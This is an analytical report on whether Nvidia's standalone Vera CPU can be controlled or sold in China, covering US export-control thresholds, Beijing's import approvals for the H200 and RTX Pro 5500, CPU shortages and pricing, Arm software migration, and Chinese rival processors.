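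The TPP formula already scores CPUs, and some Intel Xeons exceed the thresholds, so he is wrong if he means that BIS can't score them. But he is right that a useful limit is hard to find. To cover Vera, BIS would have to lower the TPP threshold below 950. That would also cover Intel's largest fifth-generation Xeon, which scores about 3,000, and AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, which scores about 1,300 by the same method. The new limit still wouldn't measure how quickly each core runs ordinary programs, which is what makes Vera useful for agents. A limit on per-core speed would cover many servers that have nothing to do with AI.

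Nvidia could also respond by disabling Vera's matrix instructions, which AI agents barely need, and BIS would then have to lower the limit again. Reducing an accelerator's score usually makes it worse at its main job, so a limit has more effect on accelerators.

How much revenue US companies would lose depends on how broad the control is. Vera sales to China are estimated at about 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and Nvidia could probably sell the same chips elsewhere while CPUs are scarce. A general limit on server CPUs would hurt Intel far more, because Intel depends much more on China. A control on Vera alone would avoid most of this damage, but it would achieve little because Chinese companies could still buy CPUs from Intel and AMD.

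Controls could also speed up China's own CPU industry, and CSET named Loongson, Alibaba's T-Head and Huawei's HiSilicon as likely beneficiaries. Two earlier cases offer some support. After the US refused Intel a licence, Tianhe-2's builders replaced its Xeon Phi coprocessors with a Chinese design, and about a year after losing Intel's laptop chips, Huawei was selling laptops with its own processor. But China already wanted its own chips in both cases, so it's hard to say how much the restrictions sped this up. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute warned of harm to American firms in Global Times' *Arm CEO says AI-capable CPUs hard to restrict due to 'widespread use'* (2026), but Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious reason to oppose controls.

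On this evidence, restricting particular buyers and very large systems makes more sense than adding Vera to the AI chip controls. BIS can then act on a military customer or a worrying supercomputer without affecting every Chinese company that needs a server. The weakness is enforcement, because BIS and Nvidia have to know where the chips go. CSET recommended that if BIS keeps controlling capable CPUs, it also consider restricting the designs and licences that Chinese companies use to develop their own, since exporting those could undermine the controls.

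Congress seems to be concentrating on accelerators. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described four bills in December 2026 without linking any of them to CPUs. Three of them are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. All three were already in a Senate version of the annual defence bill in November, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced AI chips. Its 2025 text defined the products it covers by 3A090, 4A090 and related codes, which would leave out a standalone Vera.

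The fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of rented computing power abroad. If the final wording isn't limited to AI chips, BIS could later apply it to rented CPUs without another act of Congress.

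## Beijing's approval and Chinese demand for Vera

An ordinary Chinese cloud company can probably buy standalone Veras without a US licence, but Beijing can still block their import, as it has with the H200. The US approved hundreds of thousands of H200s for Chinese buyers, but only a few tens of thousands seem to have entered the mainland by November 2026. Beijing is more lenient about foreign CPUs, at least when private companies buy them, so price and competition may be bigger obstacles for Vera than Chinese officials.

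### How Beijing held back the H200

Beijing was already restricting Nvidia's chips before the US allowed H200 sales. In September 2025 it ordered Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a GPU that Nvidia had weakened to meet US rules, according to Exame's *China pode liberar compra de novos chips da Nvidia* (2026). In January 2026 Chinese customs officials blocked the H200, but the government reversed the block within days. By the end of the month ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s, and the AI company DeepSeek got conditional permission a few weeks later.

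Despite those permissions, none of the roughly ten Chinese firms with US licences had received a single H200 by mid-June, because Chinese officials were withholding approval, Reuters reported. Apparently a Chinese company could have permission to buy the chips and still be unable to import them. Kessler testified in July that the total in mainland China and Hong Kong was a "very small quantity", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

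The first sizeable deliveries became public in August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was issuing import licences case by case, and that most of the chips the US had cleared for each company had to stay outside the mainland.

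Chinese regulators told the companies that they could ship the rest to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. Shipments there are also eligible for the case-by-case review that the US offers only for H200s going to China or Macau, because BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020. A company that wanted to satisfy both governments therefore had almost nowhere else to send the chips.

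By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, whose story CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each brought about 10,000 into the mainland. If "several" means three to six, that is 30,000 to 60,000 chips, or 3% to 7% of the 879,000 accelerators the US had approved by May. Intermediaries had brought in some more by indirect routes.

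The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, up from about $300,000 a year earlier. Even at the earlier price, 600,000 chips would fill servers worth $22.5 billion, but Nvidia reported at most $3.3 billion of Hopper sales to China in the two quarters to late October. The chips are only part of a server's cost, but that can't explain a gap this large. Nvidia may not have booked most of the sales yet, server makers from outside China may have bought the chips, or the estimate may be too high.

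When Kress announced the November halt in Hopper shipments, she said Nvidia had no current plans to send more, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). With so many chips already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia would have had little reason to send more.

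The tripling of the server price suggests that Chinese companies badly wanted the H200. Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect domestic chipmakers and reduce its dependence on the US. Huang may have contributed to this by arguing that Washington should allow sales to China so that it keeps using American technology. Phelix Lee, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, said this argument alerted Beijing to the danger of relying on Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*.

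The same worry applies less strongly to a CPU. Chinese companies already depend on Intel and AMD for most of their high-end server CPUs. If Beijing rejected Vera, many buyers would probably order from Intel or AMD instead, which would do little for Huawei.

### The RTX Pro 5500

Beijing has been more open to a weaker Nvidia chip. The RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia launched on 14 September 2026, is a GPU for professional workstations that can also run AI models. Its performance is low enough to avoid the US limits. That month China's industry ministry asked some companies how many they planned to buy and what they would use them for. It told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases, according to a report by The Information summarised in NDTV Profit's *China May Let Alibaba Buy Nvidia's RTX Chips, Information Says*. Beijing had not yet announced a final decision, and its H200 permissions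 in January are a reason not to count on that approval.

The signal also seems to depart from what officials had said over the summer. In July, according to CNA, The Information reported that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, which means running finished models, officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first. But Chinese companies want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference. The change most likely came because China was short of computing power and domestic chipmakers couldn't supply enough.

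ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent responded by ordering more than 3 million cards at about $11,400 each, and orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. By comparison, China's entire market for AI accelerators was about 4 million units in 2025, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so real demand is probably below 6 million.

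Demand for such chips can also change quickly. The RTX Pro 6000D performs about as well as the RTX Pro 5500, but large Chinese companies showed little interest in it in 2025. They thought it was too expensive for what it could do and hoped that Washington would allow better chips. Beijing's order to stop testing it probably weakened demand further.

This time the main obstacle is supply. Nvidia warned partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they requested. It plans to use much of its capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, for the Rubin generation. In November Bloomberg reported that Chinese buyers expected to receive about 1% of the 6 million chips they had ordered within four months. That would be thousands by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands more around February, according to Zaobao's *英伟达中国客户据报订购600万颗晶片 未来四个月料仅交付1%*.

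Those were the only two batches with confirmed delivery plans. According to UDN's *彭博：輝達大陸客戶訂購600萬顆晶片 未來4個月估獲交付僅1%*, one large buyer calculated internally that the big Chinese cloud companies would have about 700,000 chips by the end of 2027, or 12% of the orders, worth about $8 billion. These are the buyers' expectations, and Nvidia hasn't guaranteed them (Exame, 2026).

The RTX Pro 5500 is a more encouraging precedent for Vera than the H200, because it suggests that Beijing relents when Chinese companies are short of something domestic suppliers can't provide. But it also shows that permission from both governments may not be enough. TSMC makes Vera too, and Nvidia can sell it to American customers who don't need import approval.

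### What Beijing allows for foreign CPUs

Beijing doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Vera. The best guide is its general policy on foreign CPUs, which depends mainly on who is buying.

Government bodies face the strictest rules. In December 2023 China's finance and industry ministries told them to require "safe and reliable" processors when they buy computers and servers, and a state testing centre published a list of qualifying products. All 18 processors on the first list came from Chinese companies, including Huawei, Hygon and Phytium. The centre's criteria include how much of a product's design and production takes place in China, so Vera has almost no chance of getting on the list.

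State-owned companies have until the end of 2027 to finish switching to domestic information technology, according to Huxiu's *英伟达发布独立CPU Vera，AI Agent推动服务器CPU需求与价格双升* (2026). This affects a large part of the market, since China's state-owned telecoms companies run some of its biggest clouds. These companies have little reason to adopt a new American CPU a year before the deadline. Some may get extensions, because Chinese suppliers still provide only a small share of the country's high-end server CPUs, but extensions would mostly prolong the use of Intel and AMD machines already in place.

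The rules for state-funded data centres are less clear on CPUs. In November 2025 the government reportedly told data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete. That order seems to have been about accelerators. In August 2026 The Business Times described a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, with local suppliers providing at least 80% of "technology such as AI chips".

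If the 80% applies to all the hardware, foreign suppliers could compete for at most $59 billion over the five years, or about $12 billion a year. The real amount would be lower, because some of the budget has to go on buildings and power. Nvidia would also have to share it with Intel, AMD and makers of memory and networking equipment. However, accelerators usually cost far more than the CPUs in an AI data centre, so a site with only Chinese accelerators might reach 80% and still be able to use American CPUs.

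Private cloud companies don't seem to face a general restriction on foreign CPUs, and AMD sells to them openly. In November it presented its newest server CPUs at the China International Import Expo, a trade fair that the Chinese government organises in Shanghai. Beijing would be unlikely to let AMD promote these chips so prominently if it were about to stop private companies from buying them. AMD's previous generation already runs WorkBuddy, an office AI agent from Tencent's cloud business, according to City News Service's *AMD Showcases Next-Gen Chips, Deep Ecosystem Roots in China at CIIE*. Nvidia designed Vera for almost exactly this kind of work.

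This tolerance could end quickly. In October 2024 a Chinese cybersecurity industry group called for a security review of Intel's products, which reminded foreign chipmakers that Beijing could act against CPUs too. Nvidia may be more exposed than AMD, because it had a dispute with China's internet regulator in 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The US rule on overseas data centres, issued in November 2026, gave Beijing a newer reason to retaliate. China's commerce ministry responded by promising unspecified countermeasures, The Vanguard USA reported.

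### The June sales pitch

Nvidia offered Vera to Chinese customers in June, with delivery possible as soon as August, and Reuters reported on 12 June that the offer had attracted some interest. In March, Nvidia had said that Alibaba and ByteDance were working with it to deploy Vera, but not whether either had ordered any.

According to the report, a large unnamed Chinese cloud company planned to order more than 300 servers with two Veras each, test them, and then decide whether to place a full order. At $20,000 a chip, 600 Veras would cost about $12 million. That is less than 1% of $2 billion, the lowest estimate of Nvidia's possible yearly Vera sales in China.

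Other outlets made this sound further along than it was. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preps to sell its Vera CPUs into China*, which relied on Reuters, said Chinese cloud companies were already testing more than 300 Vera servers. iFeng's *抢Intel/AMD饭碗！NVIDIA通知中国客户：首款Vera CPU将于8月上市 现在即可下单* (2026), published two days after the Reuters story, made the same claim but cited only unnamed reports. In the Reuters story, the company hadn't yet ordered the servers, so it can't have been testing them.

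August may also have been too early for the Chinese company, which wanted two-CPU servers. SemiAnalysis said most of the early chips were going into Nvidia's large 256-CPU racks and that it expected production of two-CPU servers to increase later.

The customers' plan to use their first Veras only outside China may have been meant to avoid scrutiny from Beijing, as Tom's Hardware suggested. That is plausible after what happened to the H200. The plan also made practical sense, because many Chinese companies rent Nvidia accelerators in overseas data centres, and Vera is most useful near the accelerators that run the agent's model. The November rule on overseas data centres has since made those accelerators harder to rent. A company could learn from a test in Malaysia how well Vera runs its software, but not whether Chinese customs would let the processor in.

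News reports up to early December 2026 don't mention any Vera deliveries to Chinese customers, confirmed orders from them or refusals by Beijing. Any of these could have gone unreported, since Chinese companies have good reasons to keep quiet about buying American chips and Nvidia doesn't publish its CPU sales by country.

Nvidia's announcements about Vera's customers don't settle the matter either. In July it named OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX as companies that had received Vera, according to *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业* (郑, 2026). IThome's *AI 时代最强“芯脏* reported that in November Nvidia publicised test results from early users such as the AI search company Perplexity and the database company ClickHouse. None of the companies named was a Chinese cloud company. But Nvidia chose these examples to promote the chip, and a Chinese customer might well have asked Nvidia not to mention its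 tests.

### The CPU shortage and Vera's price

Chinese companies' strongest reason to buy Vera is that they are having trouble getting other CPUs. In February 2026, Intel quoted waits of up to six months. By June, according to Huxiu, the waits had shortened to three to four months, but Intel's and AMD's server CPU production capacity was almost fully booked and both companies had raised prices by 10% to 15%. Chinese AI operators needed about twice as many CPUs as a year earlier for a data centre of the same size. If Nvidia could deliver in August, they would wait much less time for Vera than Intel had quoted in February for its own CPUs.

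That advantage may already be smaller. In July Intel and AMD were signing longer-term supply agreements with Chinese server customers, according to TechNode's *Intel and AMD sign longer-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (2026). *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the shortage was pushing Chinese cloud and internet companies into such commitments. These deals confirm strong demand, but they leave the buyers with less money and less need for Vera.

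Vera is also expensive, at well over $20,000 a chip by SemiAnalysis's estimate. Huxiu reported that companies buying CPUs for separate servers that run agents usually choose chips with around 64 cores, at an average of about $3,000 each. On those figures, Vera costs at least $227 per core, nearly five times the $47 per core of the typical alternative. Nvidia claims that Vera completes agent tasks up to 1.8 times as fast, which would make up for less than half of that difference.

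This comparison probably overstates Vera's price disadvantage. Vera's price excludes discounts, while Huxiu's figure is an average that may include large ones. Both kinds of server also need memory, power supplies and networking, which narrows the gap for complete systems. Still, a Chinese company that only wants to run as many agents as possible for its money will probably find ordinary CPUs cheaper.

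The calculation changes if a slow CPU leaves expensive accelerators idle. Huxiu cited measurements in which CPU work took 44% to 91% of the total time for agent tasks. If Vera does that part 1.8 times as fast, a whole task takes roughly 20% to 40% less time. Two Veras cost upwards of $40,000, or about 4% of the $900,000 that an eight-chip H200 server was fetching in China. A 5% increase in that server's output would arguably cover their cost.

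An operator can get some of the same benefit more cheaply by running more agents at once, so that the accelerators work on some of them while others wait for a CPU. This keeps the accelerators busy but doesn't make any single agent faster. Vera therefore makes the most sense for customers who care how long each task takes, for example because a person is waiting for the answer.

### Software and Chinese accelerators

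Software is another obstacle, because most server programs in China are compiled for x86 processors and can't run directly on Vera's Arm cores. Developers have to recompile and retest them for Arm, or operators have to run them through translation software, which is slower. The switch to Arm is usually easy for Linux, common programming languages and web browsers, which already have Arm versions, but harder for old in-house programs and for commercial software whose supplier doesn't offer one.

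Companies that use agents to write and test software still need some x86 machines if their finished product has to run on x86 servers, because tests on Vera won't catch every fault. But ClickHouse said that its standard database software scaled almost perfectly across 176 cores, the number in two Veras, without special tuning. Although Nvidia published that result to promote the chip, it suggests that modern software can move to Vera without much work.

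Chinese companies have also adapted much of their AI work to domestic accelerators. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expected domestic designs to take nearly 90% of China's accelerator market in 2026, up from 45% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2025, TrendForce had predicted only about 50%. A person familiar with the Vera talks told Reuters that workloads built around domestic AI chips are difficult to migrate, which could limit Vera's adoption.

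One of Vera's selling points is its fast direct link to Nvidia's GPUs, which is useless to a company that runs its models on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The company could still use Vera in separate servers to run its agents' tools, and connect them to the Ascends over an ordinary network. But it would have to make two rivals' hardware work together, probably with little help from either.

The installed base is less one-sided than the 90% figure. In 2025 Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of the 4 million accelerators sold in China, or 55%, and many of those must still be running. Their owners already know Nvidia's software and might find Vera easier to adopt. But most of these accelerators can't use Vera's direct link either, because Nvidia built them for ordinary x86 servers.

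### Chinese alternatives to Vera

China has several server CPUs of its own, and buyers who must use domestic technology can choose only from these. The table compares the Chinese chips with Vera and its American rivals.

| CPU | Most cores | Runs x86 programs directly? | Main drawback for a Chinese cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | No | Price, and uncertainty about Beijing |
| Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC | Over 100 | Yes | Shortage and rising prices |
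| Hygon C86 | 128 | Yes | Limited access to advanced factories |
| Huawei Kunpeng 950 | 192 (announced) | No | Limited access to advanced factories |
| Alibaba Yitian 710 | 128 | No | A 2021 design |

Hygon may be the most direct threat because its customers can keep their x86 software. It built its first chips on a design licensed from AMD. Huxiu reported that Hygon's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 68% higher than a year earlier. Its 128-core model can run 512 threads at once and does about 15% more work per clock cycle than its predecessor, according to *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026). But core and thread counts are a poor guide to how quickly one core finishes a task, which is what Nvidia emphasises with Vera.

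Huawei has an advantage because it designs its Kunpeng CPUs to work with its own Ascend accelerators, as Nvidia does with Vera and Rubin. A company that has already moved its models to Ascend therefore has an obvious reason to choose Kunpeng. But Kunpeng and Vera both use the Arm instruction set, so every program that a Chinese company adapts for Kunpeng is easier to move to Vera later. Beijing's support for Huawei may thus have solved part of Nvidia's software problem.

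US rules make it hard for Hygon and Huawei to produce enough chips. BIS put both on the Entity List in 2019, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment hold back the Chinese factories they could use instead of foreign ones. Huawei also needs advanced manufacturing capacity for its Ascend accelerators, so it may have to choose between making more CPUs and more accelerators. While supply is limited, government bodies and state-owned companies will probably take a large share of the domestic CPUs, because they have the fewest alternatives. More privately owned cloud companies would then look abroad for CPUs.

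Alibaba is both a possible customer for Vera and a competitor. It introduced the Yitian 710, an Arm CPU for its own cloud, in 2021, so it has years of experience running server software on Arm. Replacing that chip could be difficult. The Yitian 710 has about 60 billion transistors, and the US now presumes that an advanced chip of that size is a restricted accelerator if a Chinese designer orders it from a foreign factory. Alibaba could have a successor made in China with older technology, but it would probably be slower or use more power. This may be one reason Alibaba agreed to work with Nvidia on Vera.
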